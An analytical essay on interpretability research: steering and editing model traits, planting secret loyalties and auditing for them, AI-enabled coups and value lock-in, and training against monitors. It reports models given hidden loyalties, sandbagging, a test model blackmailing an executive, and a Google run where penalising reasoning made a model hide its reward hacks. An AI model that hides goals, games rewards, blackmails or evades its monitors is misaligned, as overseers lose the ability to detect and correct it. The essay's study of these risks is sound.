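Owners don't have precise control over their models now. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT led it to flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive acts, and the problem became clear only from users' reports. Another update led Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to call itself "MechaHitler". Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives both as examples of training by guesswork, in which developers feed in data and hope the model learns the right thing. Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, wants developers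 to make "surgical edits" inside a model instead.

For anyone who distrusts a model's owners, uncertainty about how the model will behave is a safeguard. A would-be dictator who trains a model to serve nobody else can't be sure that it will obey extreme orders, and good enough tools would remove that doubt. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues more generally that, other things being equal, better alignment makes an AI takeover less likely but catastrophic misuse by people more likely. The paper also accepts that this depends on what the AI is aligned with. An AI that served everyone's interests wouldn't help a dictator. Alignment also comes in degrees, so developers might achieve enough of it to prevent a takeover without making catastrophic misuse likely, although a single misuse of a very powerful AI could be catastrophic.

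For an edit to end in value lock-in, five things have to happen:

1. Developers find the patterns behind a trait or value inside a model and change them.
2. The change gives the model the aim its owner wants, even in situations nobody has tested.
3. People who would object don't find out, or can't do anything about it.
4. The owner gains so much power through AI that no rival can remove them.
5. The AI systems, and whatever replaces them, keep the same aim indefinitely.

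Researchers have changed traits in existing models many times. Experiments also provide some evidence about how precise these changes are and whether inspectors can find a goal planted in a model. There are only arguments about whether this control could give owners unbeatable power or let them fix values permanently.

### How well developers can edit a trait

Several recent experiments build on 2025 work by Runjin Chen and others, who found patterns of activity for character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended this from single traits to whole characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and recorded the activations. These differed mainly by how much the role resembled the helpful assistant that developers train models to be.

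Models drifted away from this assistant when users confided in them or pressed them about their inner lives. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up endorsing a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. To prevent this, the researchers set a minimum, τ, for how assistant-like the activations could be. If v is the assistant direction, scaled to length 1, the correction is:

new activation = activation + v × max(0, τ − activation · v)

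The correction does nothing while the model stays in character. When the model drifts out of character, the correction adds just enough to bring it back to the minimum. Applying this to several layers of two models cut harmful responses to 1,100 jailbreak attempts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. An owner could presumably use the same method to hold a model to a propagandist's character. But the method falls far short of exact control, since about 40% of the harmful responses remained.

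Steering often reduces some of a model's abilities. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tried to steer four small models on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, a survival instinct and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Raj made a vector for each behaviour from paired examples, chose the strongest useful setting that kept losses on three general tests within a limit, and then tested it unchanged on new questions.

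| Permitted loss of accuracy | Settings that still shifted behaviour and stayed within the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 37.5% |
| 3 percentage points | 72.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 76.8% |

The shifts in behaviour carried over well to new questions, so most of the failures at the tightest limit probably came from lost ability. Some settings that passed still damaged abilities that the three tests didn't measure. The effects also carried over unevenly from multiple-choice answers to free writing, which owners would mostly want to control.

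An owner can also just tell the model what to do. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods of control on two small models, using up to 500 concepts. Compared with a well-written instruction, no method of steering activations made a model express a concept more strongly without causing more side effects. So for most purposes, interpretability currently gives owners little control they don't already have. An owner who wants to hide their control over the model may be an exception, since an instruction is probably easier to discover than a change to the activations.

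Steering can also produce a different version of a trait from the one the model's owner wanted. In the blackmail scenario, Anthropic found that adding a moderate amount of the "anger" vector made Claude blackmail the executive more often. With a large amount, the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

There is less work on editing moral values. *Where Paths Split* (2026) describes a method meant to make a model's answers match a user's chosen mixture of utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, and deontological reasoning, which judges them by duties. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) built test cases for editing a model's moral judgments and noted that most research on model editing deals with facts. Editing a model's values could be more useful to a would-be ruler than steering, because edits change the model itself, whereas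 steering stops when the operator switches it off.

Making a model loyal to one person is hard even when the loyalty is open and harmless. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 leading models acting for one person in dealings with others who pushed back. Claude Sonnet still had a harm rate of 19.4% when given special instructions to stay loyal. Models that leaked less also refused reasonable requests more often, and neither instructions nor extra training removed this trade-off.

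### Planting a loyalty without looking inside

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. One danger they identify is a secret loyalty, which makes a model advance the interests of a particular person or group while it appears to work normally. Governments increasingly use AI in national security and policy, and AI companies use it to build more AI. A model secretly loyal to an institution's leader could therefore advise officials or help train its own successors.

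Lamerton and Roger showed in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) that a limited version of this is already possible. They trained open models of three sizes to favour a particular politician in harmful ways under narrow conditions and to behave as ordinary assistants otherwise. They used normal training on example conversations and no interpretability tools.

This weakens the case against interpretability, since people who want to plant a loyalty can already do so. But the loyalty was much less dependable in conversations unlike those in the training data. A coup would also be unlike the training data, and a better understanding of the model's internals might help an owner make the loyalty hold there.

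### How an aim could last for millions of years

Past regimes depended on people. Officials and soldiers had their own wishes, leaders died, and each generation passed on its ideals imperfectly. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI able to do any job as well and as cheaply as a person could remove all these sources of change.

An institution could store its founding values as digital minds that would judge new situations, and error correction could preserve those minds almost perfectly. If copies were kept in many places, some would survive any local disaster. Other AI systems would do the work that officials and soldiers do now, and none would need ambitions of its own.

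The harder problem is that AI systems have to keep learning, which might change their values. For an important decision, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original system, tell it only what it needs to know, and follow its judgment. It could also brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the answer. The report says supervisors could also use interpretability to look for thoughts that show doubt about the institution's principles, and then redesign the systems that have them. In the extreme case, the institution could ban any philosophy that might change its mind.

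If the institution also had most of the world's economic and military power, it could watch everyone else closely enough to prevent a rival from forming. The report concludes that such an institution could last for at least millions of years, unless it met a powerful alien civilisation.

These are claims about what is feasible. The report doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to try it, and suggests that most people might never choose to bind themselves in this way. It also doesn't show that interpretability is necessary, since saved copies, votes and repeated testing could do much to prevent drift. Interpretability would probably matter more at the start, when the founders must give an AI the intended values, which the report acknowledges nobody yet knows how to do.

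### Whether inspectors can find a planted aim

The same tools can be used against a would-be ruler, because any loyalty to that person has to exist somewhere inside the model, where the tools might find it. In a 2025 exercise that Amodei found encouraging, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden aim of gaming its training scores.

The tools look less effective in the largest test so far, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of arguing against AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations and with invented documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

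An AI investigator, run on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its secret. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The table gives success rates across all the models.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper that starts the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
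| Chat, plus a helper that makes the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools don't look inside the model. Interpretability tools helped with some of the easier models. In one set of 16 runs, the investigator discovered the bias against AI regulation once by chatting and eight times with a tool that lists active features. But on models trained more strongly against confessing, interpretability tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone. Honesty steering did badly partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads.

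The hardest models had learned their behaviour from examples and had the stronger training against confessing it. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. An owner with a real secret would presumably use the methods that hide it best, so the 22.2% figure probably matters most. But the investigator was a small model that often used its tools poorly, and a better one might find more.

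Lamerton and Roger found that auditors who only talked to the model failed to expose its loyalty to the politician unless they already knew whom to ask about, and even then they seldom succeeded. Checking the training data worked much better, although a careful attacker might disguise the data. Lamerton and Roger didn't try interpretability tools, but they cite earlier work in which simple probes detected other planted behaviours.

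Outside access also wasn't enough in a test on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors without access to the models' internals couldn't identify the ones that were sandbagging. Several interpretability methods looked promising afterwards, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that the researchers by then knew which models were sandbagging. With ten models and one team of auditors, the test was better at exposing weak methods than at measuring success rates.

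### Why access decides the balance

Suppose an owner using ordinary training has a 60% chance of planting a loyalty that works when needed, and outside inspectors would find 30% of such loyalties. An attempt then has a 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% chance of working and escaping detection. These numbers are invented, as are those for what interpretability might add.

| Who has good interpretability tools | Loyalty works | Inspectors find it | Succeeds undetected |
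|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 30% | 42% |
| Only the owner | 90% | 30% | 63% |
| The owner and the inspectors | 90% | 60% | 36% |

If the tools make planting loyalties this much easier, inspectors must find more than 53% of the working ones for the public to be better off than with no tools. Publishing the methods isn't enough, because inspectors also need permission to record the model's activations. A company can also test its model with the inspectors' methods in advance and keep training until it passes.

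Useful access can go beyond a model's internals. The best tools in AuditBench need only control over how text enters and leaves the model, which an ordinary chat window doesn't give. Inspectors looking for a planted loyalty would also want the training data. Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's could provide all of this, if a company agreed to it.

Interpretability helps the defender almost without qualification when a rogue employee or a foreign hacker, rather than the owner, plants the loyalty, because the company then does the inspecting and has full access to the model. It helps least when the owner doesn't hide the aim. If a government openly trains its models to obey one leader, an audit will only confirm what everyone knows, and someone will still need the power to object.

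### How bad lock-in is

On the impersonal view, lock-in under bad values is among the worst possible outcomes, because it could affect everyone who lives over the next millions of years. Locking in even mediocre values could lose most of the value the future might have had. But if nobody learns to control advanced AI and companies keep building it, AI systems with goals nobody chose may rule permanently. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that some stability may be necessary to preserve liberal democracy, so people who hold the impersonal view may not want to rule out every kind of lock-in.

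If only existing people count, the harm from permanently fixed values depends on how long those people live. Someone with 40 years left would lose at most 40 years of freedom, but with the medicine Bostrom describes, the same person could live 1,400 years under a ruler nobody can remove. That ruler would also decide who gets the medicine. People who focus on reducing suffering would mainly care whether the fixed values tolerate suffering on a vast scale.

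People concerned with near-term harms have reason to object if a chatbot quietly argues against regulating its maker, even if its values can later be changed. They benefit from any inspection that can expose this and are worse off with any tool that hides it better.

People in all four groups might welcome having their own values locked in. But few can expect to choose which values are locked in, so most have reason to want inspectors to be ahead.

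An experiment could help to show whether interpretability tools give more help to people who plant loyalties in models or to people who look for them. Some teams would plant loyalties, with or without the tools, and try to make them hold in unfamiliar situations. Other teams would look for the loyalties using chat alone, access to the model's internals, or both the internals and the training data. AuditBench varied the investigator's tools, but its makers planted every behaviour by ordinary training. If planters gained more from the tools than inspectors did, even when inspectors had full access, that would be strong evidence for the worry that precise control lets owners fix values for good. If inspectors gained more, the remaining question would be whether companies would give them access and whether they could publish findings that embarrassed a company's leaders.

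## How much interpretability has sped up AI

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long supported interpretability, but in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he argued that the field should eventually stop publishing some of its work. He guessed that it was not yet close to findings that would make AI much more capable. But he expected that a field successful enough to matter would lead to serious capability advances before it made AI safe.

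Soares didn't want to close the field at once, because it needed to grow and secrecy would slow it down. He would have liked researchers across organisations to form a network, share everything with one another and promise not to use their findings to build stronger models. He also thought it was much more urgent to stop publishing work aimed directly at capabilities.

Opponents replied that the record showed almost no such advances, and challenged people who shared Soares's worry to name one major improvement that had depended on interpretability. Others thought he underestimated the cost of secrecy. One commenter pointed out that the field produces software tools as well as insights, and tools improve when thousands of people use them. The commenter would accept AI being six months further ahead if, five years later, everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. In *Should we publish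 mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed a compromise in which researchers would first show findings with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people, and publish the rest widely.

### What developers built from the findings

The worry that interpretability speeds up AI became concrete with H3, short for Hungry Hungry Hippos, a language-model design from December 2022. Most language models use attention, which compares each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. H3 replaces most or all of the attention with a state space model, which keeps a running summary of the text, so the computation grows only slightly faster than the text's length. Previous state space models were poor at retrieving information from earlier in a text.

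H3's designers drew on an Anthropic finding about how models with attention recall earlier text. One component marks each word with the word before it. A second, called an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it will come next. If "Mrs Okafor" has appeared once, the model will therefore predict "Okafor" after the next "Mrs". *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes a passage in which H3's designers use this finding to sketch how a two-layer attention model could solve a recall task. They then built a layer that could solve it without attention. The designers of Hyena, which builds on H3, also credited research on the mechanisms of transformers, the standard attention-based models.

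The case study's author doubted that either design would become state of the art or bring advanced AI forward by much. But Mamba, a 2023 design, built on H3 by simplifying its layout, and its creators tested it on an induction-head task. Nvidia and IBM have since released models that combine Mamba-family layers with attention. These aren't the most capable models, but the companies with the strongest ones mostly keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't rule out that they use something similar.

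Interpretability's share of the credit is harder to judge. The finding gave H3's designers a clear idea of what their layer had to do. But state space models already existed, and researchers could have discovered their poor recall just by testing them.

Findings about attention sinks reached a released model more directly. Researchers noticed that many attention heads, the components that do the comparing, put most of their weight on the first word of a text even when it is irrelevant. A head gives each word a score s and turns the scores into weights:

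weight of word i = exp(s_i) / [sum over all words j of exp(s_j)]

The weights must add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere, and the first word is a convenient place. One remedy is to add a learned number b for each head:

weight of word i = exp(s_i) / [exp(b) + sum over all words j of exp(s_j)]

If a text has two words and both score −4, the first formula gives each a weight of 50%. With b = 0, the second gives each less than 2%, so the head contributes almost nothing. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, have used a term like b since their release in August 2025. Their model card compares it to earlier work on attention sinks. OpenAI hasn't said how much the term improved the models.

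In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Potts (2025) credits the study of attention, including attention sinks, with numerous fundamental improvements. Potts also gives examples from image recognition. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a network was responding to, and used it to find a classifier that outperformed the best at the time. More recently, researchers found that some image models were using unimportant patches of background as scratch space. Adding a few blank slots for this purpose, called register tokens, improved the models. Meta's DINOv3 image models include them.

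Potts defines interpretability broadly, including ad hoc analysis guided by intuition. By that definition, interpretability has contributed to a good deal of progress in AI. If the word means tracing features and circuits, there are few clear cases of it contributing to progress, and none is known to have made a leading language model much more capable.

That record is only weak evidence about the future. One participant in the discussion of H3 observed that few capability advances of any kind carry over to larger models, so we can learn little from a run of failures, and a single success could matter a great deal. A commenter on Soares's post also relayed the argument that as models become more expensive, developers can afford less trial and error and may turn to interpretability for ideas.

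The benefits for safety had also been limited. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story. As far as the public knows, OpenAI didn't analyse the model's internals when it fixed ChatGPT's flattery that spring.

So whether interpretability work is good on balance may depend on whether its benefits to capabilities or to alignment grow faster. In the H3 discussion, a pessimist argued that capability researchers will make more use of any general finding, because improving capabilities is easier than alignment and has more people working on it. The pessimist recommended studying models' values rather than how models work in general. Another participant replied that if there are already many ways to make models more capable, one more adds little, whereas a single workable approach to alignment could be hugely valuable. This reply seems right, but it only supports interpretability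 work if that work produces such an approach.

### Using a model's internals to train it

The best-documented recent case is *Features as Rewards* (2026), in which Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire used interpretability in training to try to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that models present as fact. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding good outputs, but rewarding accuracy is expensive when a grader has to look up every claim in a long answer. The researchers used probes to estimate from a model's activations whether its claims were false.

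They worked with Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, and trained it in these steps:

1. Gemma answered questions on subjects such as biology, law and history, from a set of about 20,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out the factual claims and used web search to judge them.
2. The researchers trained one probe to find claims and another to recognise the false ones.
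3. Whenever the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to choose whether to keep, withdraw or correct it, and write a suitable response.
4. Two more probes, trained to imitate Gemini's judgments, scored the withdrawals and corrections. The original Gemma also judged whether each response was readable and on topic. The reward multiplied these scores together.
5. The researchers repeated this for 360 training steps. The reward probes always read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model in training could not raise its score just by changing its own activations.

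In the main test, the trained model wrote 32 possible responses to each flagged claim, and the probes helped choose one to insert into the answer before the model continued. Gemini found 58% fewer hallucinations than in the original Gemma's answers. The reduction had three parts:

| Where the reduction came from | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
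| Seeing its earlier corrections made it more accurate in the rest of the answer | 35 |
| The corrections and withdrawals dealt with false claims already made | 13 |

Training alone gave a reduction of only 10%, while the untrained Gemma, with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted, achieved roughly 31%. Most of the gain therefore requires the probes to keep running while people use the model.

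The model achieved that 10% while making almost as many factual claims per answer as before training, an average of 63.4 compared with 63.6. With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59.1, so a little of the larger gain may come from caution. A bigger weakness is that Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the results. If it consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the model could have learned to make claims that Gemini would mark as correct rather than claims that were accurate. The researchers checked many of the labels by hand, which makes this less likely.

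Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,818 in computing, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search. The probes also used information that Gemma could not express in words. When the untrained model generated 256 responses to each false claim, choosing among them with the probes succeeded almost 15 percentage points more often than choosing by Gemma's written scores.

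### Reliability and general ability

The training did not make Gemma noticeably more capable in general. Its average score on ten standard tests was 63.4 both before and after. It lost two points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and gained one on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

Leading models with similar general ability can also differ in reliability. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score on its general index. But the firm put Argon's hallucination rate at 15% and Astra's at 54%.

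Better reliability could still speed up AI indirectly. A model that rarely makes up facts can do more work without supervision, including AI research, and customers may pay more for it. People who think faster AI is bad should count some of this against better reliability. People who mainly care about near-term harms have more reason to welcome better reliability, since false medical or legal claims hurt people now.

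Later work from an overlapping team applies interpretability to more of the training process. Developers often train models on pairs of answers, one marked as better, without knowing everything the pairs will teach. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used features to list the concepts that distinguish the better answers from the worse ones. They found that training on Dolci, a popular open dataset, made models easier to jailbreak.

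The researchers also altered 5% of the examples used to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, so that it would learn traits such as overconfidence. They then tried four ways to stop it from learning them, such as lowering the reward when an answer showed the trait. Most of the methods greatly reduced the traits, though removing individual words from the training data worked less well on broad ones. The same approach can strengthen a trait, and the researchers used it both to improve safeguards and to make a model more playful. So far these are changes in character and reliability, and they don't show that the methods make a model better at mathematics or research.

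### Whether training on a measuring tool ruins it

Goodfire hopes for much larger gains. Its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the toy example of a model that trains on mathematics solutions written in pirate-speak, and gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. Interpretability tools can split what the model would learn from each example into labelled parts, and Goodfire wants developers to be able to keep the mathematics and discard the pirate-speak. Deleting the pirate-speak part doesn't work, because the model finds another way to learn it, so Goodfire is looking for methods that don't work against the training process.

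To some extent, Goodfire plans for its interpretability work to make AI more capable. It expects models to learn from fewer examples and developers to get a "dramatically better return" from additional computing power. The company denies that it is trying to build a general superintelligence or to make AI improve itself, and presents the work as a way to help alignment keep up with companies that are racing ahead. But if the methods work, those companies will want to use them too.

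Amodei and many safety researchers object for a different reason. A model trained using an interpretability tool may learn to fool it, and the tool could then no longer serve as an independent check.

Goodfire answers that developers could use faster tools during training and save slower, more thorough ones for the final inspection. But it acknowledges that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, so training that defeats one might defeat others.

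*Features as Rewards* provides some evidence that supports Goodfire's position. The reward probes identified good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original model's. Learning to write better corrections was apparently easier for Gemma than learning to fool the probes. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that this might change with more training.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defends research on training with model internals in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, though he doesn't know whether using such training on the most advanced models would be good overall. All training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for internals. Some things may also be easier to specify using internals,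 such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

Nanda thinks the danger depends on whether developers keep retraining a probe while they train the model. If they do, the model may gradually become impossible to probe. If they leave the probe unchanged, they can probably train a new one afterwards that works. He also questions how much developers would lose, since he doesn't yet trust any existing lie detector.

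He doubts that leading companies will use these methods soon, because doing so would require awkward changes to their training systems. A commenter disagreed and expected the work to take a few days at most. Another thought companies would adopt anything useful unless someone had already shown that it taught models to hide bad behaviour. That puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda replied that outsiders could easily run that test, and that he would probably assign it to a junior researcher. The ease of the test is a good reason to run it, but it doesn't give companies a reason to wait for the result.

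### An accidental penalty at Google

An accident at Google shows what can happen when developers penalise a model for revealing bad behaviour. In a small training run, Google unintentionally applied a penalty for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what followed, in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

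| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model learned to mention its hacks less often without hacking any less. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Someone reading the model's reasoning would then miss about four times as many hacks as before. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

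This run involved written reasoning rather than activations, and it did not produce a released model. Google's model could still gain from a shortcut without mentioning it, so it could easily score well by staying silent. Goodfire instead rewarded Gemma for good corrections and gave it little to gain from hiding anything. This difference supports Nanda's view that the method matters.

Such accidents don't always do so much damage. OpenAI also graded some models' written reasoning by mistake, and concluded that this was unlikely to have made the models much harder to monitor. Redwood Research judged in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. Google's policy, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training directly against its monitors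 or using their outputs as a training signal.

Even people who welcome faster AI should worry about a method that makes models harder to inspect, because they still need to know how large the risks are.

### A comparison that would measure the spillover

An experiment could help show how much interpretability has sped up AI. Two equally skilled teams would start with the same model, data and computing budget, but only one would have interpretability tools and findings. Each would try to raise the model's scores on general tasks such as programming, mathematics and research. A list of examples can't show the size of the speedup, because developers might have found the same improvements by trial and error a few months later.

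The main result would be the fraction of computing power, s, that the tools save in reaching the same general score. To turn this into time, suppose that other progress cuts the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year. The tools then bring that ability forward by:

months gained = 12 × ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(g)

If g is 3, a purely illustrative value, a 1% saving is worth about three days and a 10% saving about five weeks. The probes' 90-fold saving can't be used directly in this formula because it applies only to the cost of scoring one kind of output. Prasad and colleagues' comparison with Gemma's written scores is also too narrow, since it shows which method chooses better responses but not which would train a better model. A direct test would be to train a second copy of Gemma for the same total cost, using rewards from an ordinary AI grader.

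The experimenters would need to repeat the comparison with models of several sizes, since many improvements disappear in larger ones. They would also have to measure reliability separately, or a fall in hallucinations could look like a gain in general ability. Measuring speed alone would not show whether the tools had made the models harder to audit, so inspectors could also search the models for hidden faults without knowing which team had made each one.

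Even this experiment would not account for what researchers would otherwise have done. Someone who moves from building stronger models to studying how they work may slow AI down slightly, which one participant in the H3 discussion considered a benefit. Published work on features and circuits seems more likely to have sped up AI by days or weeks in total than by many months, because little of it is known to have improved the general ability of leading models. Training on internals could increase the speed-up soonest, because its purpose is to use findings to make better models.

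## How much capability testing has sped up AI

Other people may use a capability test in ways that speed up AI, even though testing a model doesn't make it more capable. Investors may put in more money after an impressive result. Developers may learn what to fix from a poor result, or train their models on the test tasks.

### Results that attract investment

The best-known capability results come from METR, the testing organisation that Christiano helped to start. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve, in essence:

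chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^b]

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success.

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 20 November 2026) estimated it at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found that it doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year.

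The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

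Investors and executives pay attention to the chart anyway. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that Wall Street investors study it for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the highest score. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, told readers that the chart shows how long AI can keep working before it makes mistakes. METR warns against reading it as working time, because a time horizon measures how hard a task is. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

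None of this shows that the chart caused much investment. Investors can also look at AI companies' sales, or try the models. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argues that a record score won't by itself persuade businesses to hand work over to AI. METR has also published results that made AI look worse. In a 2025 trial, software developers who used AI tools thought they were about 20% faster but were 19% slower, and sceptics cited this as proof that the excitement was mostly hype. METR later estimated that the tools were by then making developers about 20% faster.

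METR takes no money from AI companies, but the major ones give it computing credits in exchange for help testing their models. It therefore has no obvious financial reason to flatter them, though it depends on their cooperation.

### Results that show developers what to fix

A developer who sees exactly where a model fails can work on that weakness. *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (Guthmann, 2026) started a forum discussion in which several people thought this was a serious drawback of testing. One of them, NickLaing, expected benchmarks to speed up AI slightly by giving companies clear targets and better ways to measure progress.

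AI companies behave as if detailed findings could help their rivals. METR spent about eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic then removed much of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's report, Anthropic did this to keep confidential information from advancing other developers. OpenAI, by contrast, shared one of its own measures, how well its models predict text before any further training. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

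These examples concern a company's private data, which reveals far more than an outside test score. The largest developers can also find their models' weaknesses without outside help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, succeeded at 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A company with figures like these learns little from a public test about what to fix next.

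Public tests can be a poor guide to how well AI does real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projecting from benchmark scores gives task lengths more than 30 times as long in both cases. A developer who worked only on raising the score might therefore gain much less in actual research than the score suggests. Smaller developers probably have more to learn from published tests, because they can't collect data on real tasks themselves.

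### Tasks that become training tasks

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models, and it works best when a computer can check the answer. A computer can check the answers to METR's tasks, so a developer who obtained them could use them for training almost unchanged. METR therefore keeps most of its tasks private. When it tests a model that anyone can download, it uses only hosting companies that agree not to keep its data. But as Marcus notes in *The latest AI scaling graph*, METR has published some examples, and developers could write many more tasks like them.

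The best-known case of a developer with access to a test is FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI funded the test and had access to it. When it came out, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems, and OpenAI's o3 later scored 25%. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, points out that OpenAI ran that test itself and used much more computing power than usual. OpenAI's access doesn't show that it trained on the problems, but outsiders had less reason to trust the score than if Epoch AI had kept all the problems secret.

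Training on test tasks speeds up AI only if the model learns skills that it can use elsewhere. If it memorises the answers, its score rises without any gain in ability, and people who rely on the score will overestimate the model. A few hundred test tasks are unlikely to teach a leading model much, since developers can make or buy far more. A popular test may have a larger effect by leading developers to build thousands of similar training tasks. There is little public evidence of how often this happens.

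### Christiano's estimate of the cost

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano offered a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI.

One reason he thought the cost was small is that early progress uses up easy improvements that somebody would otherwise make later. He guessed that if better agents brought AI forward by one day, about half a day would come back as slower progress afterwards. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that an extra day once AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day now, because more people will be working on the risks and will have more realistic systems to study. Measured in present days, the net effect of losing one day now is:

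days given back × value of a later day − 1

With Christiano's figures, this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the acceleration does no harm. The table shows how much the result changes with other values.

| Days given back | Later day worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano thought a later day might often be worth much more than twice as much as an earlier one, so the trade could well be worthwhile. He still opposed deliberately speeding up agents to improve safety. Someone who counts only people alive now, and thinks the risk is low, may not think losing the day is bad.

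This calculation leaves out the benefit, so it can't produce a ratio of five or ten. The benefit comes from his separate guess about how far better understanding could cut risk. If the cut is 20%, a ratio of five to ten means acceleration adds back only 2% to 4%.

The next table shows the ratio if no time is given back, and if the benefit is only a tenth as large. Christiano didn't say how much of the harm is canceled by the time given back in the final ratio, so the table gives two possibilities.

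| Assumption about returned time | Full benefit | A tenth of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| As Christiano assumed | 5 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
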